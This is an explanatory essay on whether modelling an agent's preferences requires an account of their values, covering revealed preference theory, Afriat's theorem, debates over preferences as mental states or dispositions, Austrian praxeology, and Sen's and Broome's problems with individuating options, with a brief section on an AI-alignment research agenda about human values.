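# Modelling agents' preferences: does it need an account of their values first, or are agency and choice enough?

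## What is the question, and what do choice, preference, value and agency mean?

A model of preferences describes how an agent, usually a person, ranks its options. Economists use such models to forecast what people will buy, decision theorists to define consistent choice, philosophers to work out what makes a life go well, and engineers to build software that serves its users. They disagree about where to start. Some start with the agent's choices, look for a pattern in them, and then draw conclusions about the agent's values. Others reply that nobody can interpret the choices without first assuming something about what the agent values, or about what is worth valuing.

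The dispute over what lies behind preferences grew out of a change in economics, when preference became the basic notion. Economists had largely agreed that people choose whatever promises them the most pleasure, so a preference was just the result of comparing two amounts of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) traces the change to Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto, around the turn of the twentieth century. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings.

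Suppose that each morning Maya ranks an evening with a book above an evening with her phone, but each evening she picks the phone. She never picks television when either of the others is available, so she reads on nights when the phone is away for repair. What does Maya prefer, what does she value, and what is good for her? Her morning ranking suggests that the answer to all three questions is the book, but her evening choices suggest that the answer to at least the first is the phone.

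### From choices to numbers

Choice data record which option an agent took from which set of options, and under which conditions. Maya's evenings give three entries. She takes the phone when the options are book, phone and television, and also when they are only book and phone. When they are book and television, she takes the book. The ranking she states in the morning is harder to classify, because an observer can treat it as one more piece of behaviour or as a report on her own mind, and would give it very different weight in each case.

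A preference is a ranking of one option above another, but people dispute what kind of thing that ranking is. Many economists treat it as a pattern in choice, a view called revealed preference theory. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, holds that preferences are states of mind which, together with beliefs, cause choices. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), likewise treat preference as a kind of judgement that explains choice. If preference is a pattern in choice, Maya's choosing the phone in the evening is all there is to her preferring it then. If it is a judgement about which option is better, she may prefer the book and pick up the phone anyway, or she may change her mind between breakfast and nine o'clock.

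A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a more preferred option gets a higher number. Hausman illustrates this with someone who lists options on lined paper, putting preferred options on higher lines and equally preferred ones on the same line. The person then numbers the lines in any way that increases towards the top, and these numbers are the utilities. They don't measure pleasure or usefulness, and nobody tries to accumulate them.

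A representation theorem states when such numbers exist. For a finite set of options the ranking has to meet two conditions. It must be complete: for any options A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. And it must be transitive: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. When both hold, and only then, there is a function *u* such that

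*u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B.

A companion result starts one step earlier, from choices. Suppose the agent makes a choice from every set of options. Suppose also that if she chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y and rejects x from another set that contains both. Then her choices yield a complete and transitive ranking, and she always chooses an option ranked highest among those available. She can be described as maximising a utility function, whatever is going on in her head.

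Maya's choices pass the test. If the phone gets 3, the book 2 and television 1, she always takes the available option with the highest number. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would work just as well, since only the order matters. If she instead took television whenever the choice was between television and the phone, no three numbers would work, because the phone would need a higher number than the book, the book a higher number than television, and television a higher number than the phone.

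A ranking alone is not enough for some purposes, such as weighing risks. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances between options as well, by asking about lotteries. Suppose that in the evening Maya is indifferent between the book for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the phone and a 1/4 chance of television. Set television at 0 and the phone at 1. If she values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances, the book's value is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which further conditions on her preferences among lotteries allow this description. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, so 1 for television, 4 for the book and 5 for the phone would represent her preferences equally well. This is why we can't use the numbers to tell whether Maya gets more out of her phone than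 her brother gets out of his.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates two disagreements about utility. One is whether preferences define utility or merely help an observer discover it. The other is whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. The theorem doesn't settle either question. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that such theorems can't establish what an agent's beliefs and desires are or show that she ought to maximise expected utility. At a minimum, the 3 assigned to the phone doesn't explain why Maya picks it, since it would be the same whether she acted from boredom or from love of her friends.

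All of this assumes an agent who makes the choices. Agency is the capacity to use information to act towards goals. Maya shows it when she finds the phone battery dead and goes upstairs for the charger. The definition is deliberately broad. Decision theorists usually have a deliberating person in mind, but researchers have also fitted their models to rats and pigeons, as Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*.

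### Three things called "value"

From here on, an agent's values are what it cares about and its reasons for ranking options as it does. Maya may care about learning, rest, or being someone who reads. Welfare is what is good for the agent. The good is what is worth wanting or promoting, whether or not anyone wants it. The difference between welfare and the good shows up in ordinary English, where "it is good for him to talk to her" is a claim about welfare, while "it is good that you came" need not be about anyone's welfare in particular.

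What a person cares about, what is good for her, and what is good overall can differ. Suppose Maya spends her evenings on the phone because her lonely sister writes to her then. Maya cares about her sister but loses sleep, and it may still be good that her sister has someone to write to. Cases like this led the economist Amartya Sen to stress that people choose out of commitments and concern for others as well as self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare.

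Welfare has no agreed definition. Some identify it with material conditions, some with the satisfaction of a person's wishes, and some with a state of mind such as happiness. Maya's phone could score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Philosophers also disagree about how welfare relates to the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes one theory on which the good is the sum of what is good for each person. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone, whereas G. E. Moore found it hard to make sense of "good for" at all. Others try to construct the good from idealised preferences, the ones people would have with better information and reflection.

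Writers on artificial intelligence often use the phrase "human values" without distinguishing these senses. The blog post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* argues that the phrase obscures the difference between what people prefer and what the writer thinks is morally good, and that it leaves unclear which humans are meant. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the word "value" in older disciplines.

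### What is the model for?

A company that wants to predict what Maya will do tonight needs only a model that ranks the phone first. The forecast will be right every time, whether or not the model's numbers stand for anything in her head.

Explaining Maya's choice requires more than recording it. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) illustrate the usual form of explanation, which cites a person's desires and beliefs. Franz left his office for Starbucks because he wanted coffee and believed that Starbucks had some and the office had none. "Maya took the phone because she ranks it first" cites no such desire or belief if the ranking merely records that she takes it.

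Another job is to judge whether Maya is choosing well and to advise her, or someone acting for her, on what to do about her evenings. This differs from predicting what she will choose, and the difference matters for online platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose preferences conflict, and shows that a platform that maximises engagement (roughly, how much people use it) can fail to maximise what those users get out of it. Engagement is a good proxy for some platforms and some kinds of content, but you can't tell from engagement data alone whether it is a good proxy on Maya's platform.

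The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that one model cannot do all these jobs, which he divides slightly differently into guiding one's own choices, assessing someone's choices, and predicting and explaining them. Buchak (2009) sets out his argument in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name. If utility merely summarises choices, decision theory cannot explain what caused them. If utility measures how good the outcomes really are, the theory can assess choices but cannot explain them, because people act on their beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs may be wrong. Bermúdez concludes that, since the jobs depend on one another, decision theory can do none of them. Buchak doubts this last step. Someone assessing a decision may know things that the person deciding did not, so a theory could be fit for assessing choices without being fit for guiding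 them.

Her reply seems right, and it means that the answer to the main question may differ from job to job. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that utilities should count as psychologically real when the aim is to describe people, but as mere representations of preference when the aim is to say how they ought to choose. Part of the appeal of the second claim is that people can follow the resulting advice without knowing their own utilities. On the representation view, as Buchak notes, "maximise expected utility" comes down to "have preferences that satisfy the axioms". But this advice is limited, since Maya could learn from it that she should bring her mornings and evenings into line, but not which of them to change.

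### Where to begin

The choice-first method starts from agency and choice and derives claims about values from them. Thoma, who defends a version of it, holds that the preferences in a decision model should re-describe the agent's choices, and that an observer can then infer the agent's deeper attitudes from the pattern of those preferences. If a longer record showed that Maya reads on evenings when no messages are waiting, that would be some evidence that she cares about her friends and not about the screen.

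In the values-first method, the observer settles some account of values before modelling preferences. Its defenders will ask how the observer knew to sort the evenings by messages and not by the colour of the phone case, or why a choice Maya made when exhausted should count as her preference and not as a lapse. Answers often rest on a normative assumption, a premise about what is valuable, rational or mistaken that the observations do not supply. The observer needs a view of what this agent cares about in the modest form of the method, and of what is worth caring about in the stronger form.

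On a middle view, the observer must work out both together. Neither choices nor values come first, because the observer tests each interpretation of the choices against an interpretation of the agent's mind. This view descends from David Lewis and Donald Davidson, who imagined a "radical interpreter" starting from the physical facts about a stranger and working out what the stranger believes, desires and means. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the argument that the interpreter could do this without further empirical information.

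### Structure and content

An account of a person's values can describe their content or their structure. The content is what she values, such as books, friends and sleep. The structure is what kind of thing values are, for instance a ranking, a set of feelings, or a set of reasons. Someone could insist on settling the structure first and still learn the content from her choices.

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2020) loosely defines values as "stuff people care about" and argues that aligning an AI system with them probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of their structure, though not necessarily of their content. Worley also argues that we could not leave this work to the AI, because we are currently too confused about values to check its answer.

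Worley thinks preference rankings are the wrong structure. A ranking measures what people care about, and a measure tends to stop matching its target once something optimises hard for it (Goodhart's law). It is also hard to decide how general a preference should be. General preferences, such as "Maya likes books better than her phone", apply to new situations but can turn out inconsistent. A more specific preference, such as "Maya likes the phone better at this precise moment", avoids the inconsistency but gives little information about what she will prefer tomorrow.

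Worley's agenda therefore reverses the usual order by placing preferences after decisions. Some process in the agent generates decisions. Values are the inputs that determine what it decides, and preferences are statistical regularities that an observer finds in the resulting actions. The exception is that people notice their own preferences, and this can affect what they do next. Worley's best guess is that values consist of valence, the positive or negative charge of a mental state, which the brain may produce by trying to minimise errors in its predictions. If so, finding out what people value is partly a problem for neuroscience.

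In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two good objections. He agreed that people are confused about human values but denied that they must resolve this first, since his friends are confused too and he still considers them more or less aligned with him. He also doubted that the process behind a thing is easier to model than the thing itself, since humans are much easier to model than evolution. Worley conceded that the deeper route is harder, but defended it as a bet that the easier ones will fail. Shah replied that he had seen few arguments that they would fail, only assertions, which is a reasonable description of the exchange.

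Charlie Steiner objected that nobody can simply write down the correct structure of values, any more than their correct content, because both are attempts to make a vague human concept precise. He also thought the agenda mixed levels of description. In his view, physics contains no special "decision process", and an observer finds one only by choosing to describe a body as an agent that could have done otherwise. Preferences are then patterns in the same events, described at a slightly higher level, so they come neither before nor after decisions. Steiner was willing to believe that the brain rates most decisions in a single currency of valence, but denied that this is what people mean by their values. Worley accepted that the model was a first pass with "a lot of hand waving", and replied that neuroscience was necessary but only part of the work.

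Maya's case illustrates Steiner's worry. The inputs to her evening decision include her affection for her friends, the glow of the screen, and the fact that the phone is nearer than the book. Only the first looks like something she cares about. Worley's definition needs a rule for distinguishing inputs that are values from those that merely influence her decision, and valence does not obviously provide one, since a glowing screen can feel good too.

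## Can preferences be read off choices alone?

An observer who records only what Maya chose and what else she could have chosen doesn't need to separate the effect of her affection for her friends from that of the screen's glow. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on such records, and over the next thirty years he, Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat worked out how much we can infer from them. Their results are the best argument for starting from choice.

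### From shopping baskets to a utility function

Economists had already replaced pleasure with rankings, but rankings can't be observed either. Samuelson wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and derive the laws of demand from a restriction on purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys one basket when she could afford another never buys the second when she could afford the first. This is close to the condition that Maya's choices met. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, notes that the phrase "revealed preference" came only ten years later, and that historians now dispute how much of a behaviourist Samuelson was.

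The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it doesn't rule out longer cycles. Suppose a man buys a kilo of apples for 2 when pears cost 1 and plums 3. The next day he buys a kilo of pears for 2 when plums cost 1 and apples 3, and the day after that a kilo of plums for 2 when apples cost 1 and pears 3. He has put apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples, yet no two of his purchases violate the weak axiom. In 1950 Houthakker proposed a strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. Choices can satisfy the weak axiom but violate the strong one only when there are three or more goods, which *Transitivity of preferences* credits to a 1958 proof by Rose.

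Houthakker's axiom implies a symmetry in demand that Samuelson's does not. If a shopper maximises utility and we compensate her for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of apples changes her demand for pears exactly as much as the same rise in the price of pears changes her demand for apples. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson at first said he could not see that the missing symmetry was an important problem, but after Houthakker supplied it, he said he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of utility theory.

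Afriat's contribution, in 1967, was to handle the finite lists of purchases that economists actually have. Write *p*ᵗ for the prices on occasion *t* and *x*ᵗ for the basket bought, so that *p*ᵗ·*x* is what basket *x* would have cost that day. A purchase reveals *x*ᵗ as preferred to any basket that cost no more, and as strictly preferred to any basket that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that there is no chain in which *x*¹ is revealed preferred to *x*², *x*² to *x*³, and so on up to *x*ᴷ, while *x*ᴷ is strictly revealed preferred to *x*¹. Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, says that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers *u*ᵗ and positive numbers *λ*ᵗ such that, for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*,

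*u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + *λ*ᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x*ˢ − *x*ᵗ).

It also says that these numbers exist exactly when some continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function fits the list. A function fits if it gives each purchased basket at least as high a number as any basket that cost no more that day. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) reports Hal Varian's reading of the inequalities, in which *u*ᵗ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion *t* and *λ*ᵗ is the utility of a little more money on that occasion. The inequality then means that the utility she would have gained by choosing another basket is at most what the extra money it would have cost was worth to her.

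Two shoppers, Ana and Ben, buy rice and beans by the kilo on two days.

| Shopper and day | Price of rice, beans | Buys | Pays | Cost of the same shopper's other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Monday | 1, 2 | 1 rice, 2 beans | 5 | 4 |
| Ana, Tuesday | 2, 1 | 2 rice, 1 beans | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, Monday | 1, 2 | 2 rice, 1 beans | 4 | 5 |
| Ben, Tuesday | 2, 1 | 1 rice, 2 beans | 4 | 5 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, Ana could have bought the other day's basket for less than the one she chose. Afriat's inequalities therefore require her Tuesday utility to be at most her Monday utility minus Monday's *λ*, and her Monday utility to be at most her Tuesday utility minus Tuesday's *λ*. Adding the two shows that the *λ*s sum to zero or less, which is impossible because both are positive, so no increasing utility function fits her purchases.

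The function has to be increasing because one that gives every basket the same number would fit anyone's purchases, since someone who is indifferent to everything may buy anything. GARP has content only if the observer assumes that Ana wants something more than what she has. The weakest sufficient assumption is local non-satiation, which means that close to any basket there is another she likes better. So the observer needs a premise about value from the start, though it is a thin one about what Ana values and makes no claim about what is worth valuing. No list of purchases could establish this premise, because universal indifference fits every list.

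Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), to measure how far a shopper falls short of consistency. Every budget is multiplied by the same factor before counting which baskets the shopper could afford, and the index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. Ana scores 4/5, because with 4 to spend instead of 5 she no longer passes up anything cheaper. Her purchases can't show whether she wasted the other fifth, as the word "efficiency" suggests, or wasted nothing because her tastes changed overnight.

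Ben's purchases pass. Setting both his utilities to 0 and both *λ*s to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's recipe for turning such numbers into a utility function gives, for *r* kilos of rice and *b* of beans,

*U*(*r*, *b*) = the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 4 and 2*r* + *b* − 4.

Both of Ben's baskets score 0, and nothing he could afford on either day scores more. But the inequalities also hold if his Monday basket scores 1 and his Tuesday basket 0, or the other way round. All three functions fit his purchases perfectly, but each ranks the two baskets differently. His purchases don't show which ranking is right, because he couldn't afford either basket on the day he bought the other.

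Even so, they have predictive value. Suppose rice and beans both cost 1 and Ben spends 3. One of the functions predicts that he buys a kilo and a half of each, another predicts two kilos of rice and one of beans, and the last predicts the reverse. GARP rules out less than one kilo of rice or more than two. If he bought three kilos of rice, for instance, he would be passing up his Monday basket, which would now cost the same. But on Monday he chose that basket over three kilos of rice, even though the rice was cheaper. To make more precise predictions, economists usually assume a particular family of utility functions and estimate the rest from the data, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe.

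### Three claims under one name

Beck distinguishes three things that people mean by revealed preference theory. The first is the research programme that led to Afriat's theorem. The second is a claim about evidence, that economists should test their theories only against choices. The third is the claim that preferences are only patterns in choice. Someone can use Afriat's theorem and reject both claims. Dietrich and List add that the claim about evidence doesn't imply the third. An archaeologist whose only evidence is broken pots can still have theories about the people who used them.

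Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the most radical position in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). As Dietrich and List summarise it, only choices count as evidence in economics, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and economists should ideally represent choices as the maximisation of something. Leaving psychology out has practical advantages. Psychologists disagree about how people decide, and an economist who takes no side can't pick the wrong one. The theory also applies to agents who reach their decisions in quite different ways.

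Dietrich and List accept Gul and Pesendorfer's worry that some enthusiasts want to replace the theory of choice with brain science, but reject their other worries. They argue that sciences gain new kinds of evidence as instruments improve, and that economics is no exception. They also see no reason why every good theory must assume that people maximise something, since psychologists such as Herbert Simon have offered well-defined alternatives. They have the stronger argument, at least about evidence. If a questionnaire improved a forecast of what Ana will buy, an economist who refused to read it would predict her choices less accurately.

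### What Sam thought he was eating

The argument from belief is that the same choice can express different preferences, depending on what the person believes. Suppose Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado. If preferences are patterns in choice, he seems to prefer eating the wasabi to leaving it alone, and a host who relied on this would serve him more. In Guala's version, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed.

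This problem didn't arise with Ana and Ben because consumer theory assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. Without that assumption, an observer can't solve the problem by inferring beliefs from the same behaviour, because each inference depends on the other. We can infer from the spoonful that Sam didn't recognise the wasabi if we already know he hates it, or that he likes wasabi if we already know he recognised it. If we know neither, we can infer very little about his beliefs or his preferences.

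Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the observer needs some facts about beliefs, but argues that they belong in the description of the options. On her proposal, the description must agree with what the agent believes about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature that would change a choice depending on whether the agent believes it is present. Under such a description, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado". His preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way, and the observer doesn't have to say what motivated him.

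Beck replies that the second condition reintroduces the motives without calling them that. Sam would choose differently if he believed the paste was wasabi, presumably because he dislikes wasabi. The features that matter to his choice are exactly those that his preferences track, so an observer following Thoma's instructions would look for the same information as one following a rival account that mentions preferences explicitly.

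Beck is probably right about why the features matter, but this weakens Thoma's proposal less than he thinks. An experimenter can tell Sam what is on the spoon, watch him put it down, and add "wasabi" to the description without any theory of why he dislikes it. But the proposal cannot rescue the claim that choices alone are enough evidence of preferences, because the experimenter has to know what Sam now believes. Guala makes this point about a simpler version of the proposal, which treats beliefs as background conditions. He thinks it is good science, but that it uses the psychological concepts behaviourists set out to eliminate. Hausman notes another awkward result, which is that Tony and Vincent now make different choices when they walk through the same door, even though nobody watching the door could tell.

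None of this requires an account of value. The observer needs to know that Sam expected avocado, which is a fact about his mind, but needs no opinion on whether wasabi is worth eating. This is less clearly true when a choice depends on which options are available, as when a guest leaves the last slice of cake out of politeness.

### Can a pattern explain the choices in it?

The other standard objection, the argument from causality, is that a ranking which merely records that Maya took the phone cannot explain why she took it. Yet economists cite preferences as causes of choices, and a choice cannot cause itself.

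Some philosophers answer with an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first alone would change the second. On this account, one choice can cause another. A cook's choice to turn on the gas leads him to light the burner, since he would not have lit it if someone had stopped him from turning on the gas. So perhaps a woman's choice of coffee over tea can explain why she prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea.

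Beck asks what the intervention would look like. If someone jogged the agent's hand so that it landed on the tea, and left everything else about her as it was, she would still pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever in her produces both, and that isn't a choice. This seems right, and it rules out treating one choice as the cause of the other.

A behaviourist could instead say that a preference is a set of claims about what someone chooses in different circumstances, and that the circumstances explain the choices. This works for simple cases. Guala describes a harder one, in which two neighbours give nothing to the Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give, and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. To tell them apart, the behaviourist must count Tony's expectations among his circumstances, which again appeals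 to his mental states. Beck adds that Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if others did, even before anything changes. The view that preferences are patterns in choice doesn't clearly explain why regret should be evidence of this. The evidence would be useful to an organiser, because news of other people's pledges could persuade Tony to give but wouldn't persuade Vince.

### If preferences aren't patterns, what are they?

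Hausman holds that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them, and total because they include everything the agent considers relevant. Maya's ranking of her evenings by enjoyment alone is partial, since she also cares about her sister. A total evaluation need not be careful, well informed or selfish. But if Maya's total evaluation already includes everything that moves her apart from beliefs and constraints, she cannot choose against it, and saying that she took the phone because she preferred it tells us little. Beck concedes this for single choices, but argues that a ranking that accounts for hundreds of choices rules out many hypotheses about how the person decides.

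Dietrich and List also hold that preferences are mental states, but their definition is less demanding. A state counts as a preference if it plays the role of motivating action, whatever it is made of and whether or not the agent is aware of it. They argue that the best economic theories contain something playing this role, and that in other sciences we provisionally believe in what the best theories contain, as physicists believe in electrons. Behaviourists can accept this principle about science and still resist the conclusion that preferences are real mental states. The model of Ben contains a utility function, but the dispute is over whether anything in Ben himself ranks every possible basket of rice and beans.

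Thoma holds that preferences in economics only re-describe choices, because people seldom form attitudes as specific as the preferences a model assigns them. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* she describes a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. For her preferences to come out consistent, the model has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". But on the first morning the woman simply fancied coffee and didn't think about meetings at all.

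Beck answers that a mental state can be more complicated than what passes through someone's mind. Whatever would have made the woman respond to a meeting was already there on the first morning, and we can count all of it as her preference. He adds that if we had watched her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice we had seen but still be wrong about her preferences. Thoma can reply that preferences cover what people would choose as well as what they do choose. But something about the woman must make it true that she would choose tea if she had a meeting, and a choice she hasn't made can't be what makes it true.

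Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions, like the fragility of a vase. We know to handle a fragile vase with care without knowing what happens inside the glass when it breaks. A preference depends on beliefs, and very different things can underlie it. After a bad pizza, Tony refuses pepperoni three times, first out of nausea, then after thinking it over, and finally from habit. Each time, it is correct to say that he prefers not to have it. Hermit crabs have preferences too, since they abandon poor shells more readily than good ones when researchers give them electric shocks.

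Guala uses committees to argue that preferences aren't always mental. A car buyer who chooses between two cars by which wins on more of comfort, speed and price can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can produce the same cycle. Better advice might fix the buyer's preferences, but the committee needs a different voting rule. Guala also complains that Dietrich and List define mental states so loosely that it is hard to see why anyone argues about mentalism. Behavioural economists wanted their colleagues to study how people decide, and relabelling the utility function as a mental state would not satisfy them.

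Guala's view seems to fit best with what economists do. It explains why they can say so much about demand while knowing so little psychology, and why psychology matters when someone wants to change a preference or forecast behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. It only partly supports behaviourism, because it treats preferences as dispositions, which go beyond any list of actual choices.

### Mises and Rothbard: starting from purpose

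The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises also started from action, but he would have seen little need for evidence like Ana's receipts. In *Human Action* (1949) he tried to derive economics from one proposition, that people act on purpose, and called the resulting discipline praxeology. He thought the proposition certain, because denying it is itself a purposeful act. His follower Murray Rothbard supplied the account of preference in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that a man who spends an hour at a concert when he could have seen a film demonstrates that he ranked the concert higher.

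The economist Sweezy had objected that this kind of reasoning is circular, since it explains people's actions by their desires but infers those desires only from the actions. Rothbard replied that action is by definition motivated by some desire, so we know in advance that the man wanted something, and we learn what it was from his choice. This answers the objection, but it also makes having desires part of the definition of an agent, so praxeology begins with agency and valuing together.

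In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) state the theory in formal logic and check its consistency by computer. In their version, a person demonstrates a preference for end E over end F at time *t* if she performs an action aimed at E while a different action, aimed at F, is available to her. A separate axiom requires her ranking of ends at that time to include every preference she demonstrates.

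This gives us less information than Samuelson's theory in two respects. First, a single choice shows that the agent ranks the chosen end above the others, but not how she ranks the others. When Maya picks up her phone at nine o'clock, she doesn't demonstrate whether she prefers books to television. The formal theory nevertheless assumes that she ranks them, and Komendarczyk and colleagues single this out as a hidden premise that no finite history of choices could establish. Second, the theory attaches each ranking to a moment, and no axiom connects one moment with the next. It can therefore accommodate Ana's purchases, since she may rank one basket higher on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But her past choices, however many we collect, then imply nothing about what she will do on Wednesday.

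Praxeology deals with Sam's wasabi by identifying actions through their meaning. Walking for exercise and walking to work are different actions even if the steps are the same, and Sam's action was eating avocado. But the observer sees only a man using a spoon, so to apply this definition she must already know which end his action served and which ends his alternatives would have served. She therefore needs more information about the agent's aims at the outset than she would under Samuelson's version of choice-first. She still doesn't need to judge which aims are good. Mises regarded ultimate ends as purely subjective, varying between people and over time for the same person.

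### Forecasts, explanations and advice

Choice data come closest to being enough on their own when we use them to predict other choices. Ben's first two purchases let us narrow his third to a range, assuming that he wants more than he has, knows what he is buying and keeps the same tastes. Predicting choices between unfamiliar options is harder. Someone's past votes between two candidates help us predict a vote between two new ones only if we can tell what the voter wanted from the old ones. This is why Hausman denies that predictions should rest on past choices alone.

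Preferences alone cannot explain choices. Explaining why Sam took a spoonful of wasabi means mentioning that he thought it was avocado, and explaining why Tony gives nothing to the fair means mentioning what he expects of his neighbours. These are facts about minds, and the equivalent for the committee is a fact about its voting rules. An observer can learn these facts without deciding whether wasabi, fairs or new colleagues are worth having. The arguments from belief and causality therefore count against leaving psychology out, but they don't show that anyone needs an account of the good before modelling preferences.

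Advice is different because a consistency test can't show which of Ana's choices was the mistake, or whether either was, just as it can't for Maya's mornings and evenings. With more psychological information, Ana's adviser might learn that she was tired on Monday and cooking for a friend on Tuesday. The adviser would still have to decide whether tiredness counts against a choice and whether friendship counts in favour of one, which can't be settled by her receipts or her state of mind on those days.

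## Does describing the options already say what the agent values?

A guest at a dinner can take the last apple in the fruit bowl or have nothing. She has nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude, but she would take that same apple if the bowl held a second one. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) uses this example to show how good manners can violate the consistency axioms. The guest chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, so no numbers assigned to the options can fit both choices.

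Few people would call her confused. But imagine another guest who is hungry, has no manners and wants only to eat as much fruit as he can. If he made the same two choices, we would wonder what went wrong the first time, even though the choice data are identical. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside choice, such as objectives, values or norms. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining individual rankings into a social one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen extended it so that it no longer needed to assume that a society's choices are internally consistent. In a later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he accepts that there are practical reasons to keep using consistency conditions, but argues that any attempt to defend or even interpret them without an external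 reference will be flawed.

The obvious reply is that we described the options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and the guest ranks them coherently, with taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees with Sen that we must look at people's motives to find out whether they are inconsistent, but denies that this conflicts with standard theory.

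The reply depends on how the observer individuates options, that is, decides whether two options are the same or different. An observer who distinguishes apples by how many are left, but not by whether the clock has struck nine, already seems to have some idea of what dinner guests care about.

### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome showed where this kind of reply can lead, using a man called Maurice. When the choice is between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. (Going to Rome instead seems to him cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) With ≻ for "preferred to", his preferences are

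home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

This is a cycle, but Maurice has a sensible explanation for each step. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two options. Let *H*ᵣ be staying at home having turned down Rome, and *H*ₘ staying at home having turned down mountaineering. Now

*H*ᵣ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ *H*ₘ,

which is transitive.

But the same repair works for people who have no sensible explanation for their preferences. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his cycle disappears too.

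It works for any choices. We can label each option with the menu it came from, so that "home" becomes "home, from the menu of home and Rome". Each labelled option then appears on only one menu. We then assign 1 to every labelled option the agent took and 0 to every one she left. On each menu she took the option with the highest number, so she is maximising a utility function.

With three options, there are four menus of two or more, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to choose one option from each menu. Only six of these fit a strict ranking of the three original options. Once we add the labels, all 24 fit, so transitivity no longer rules any of them out. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. The labelled model also can't forecast choices, because it assigns no numbers to the options on a menu the agent hasn't faced.

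### Broome's two remedies

Broome suggested two ways to restrict the splitting of outcomes. Under his principle of individuation, the modeller treats two outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. His rational requirement of indifference lets the modeller split outcomes as finely as she likes, but requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational.

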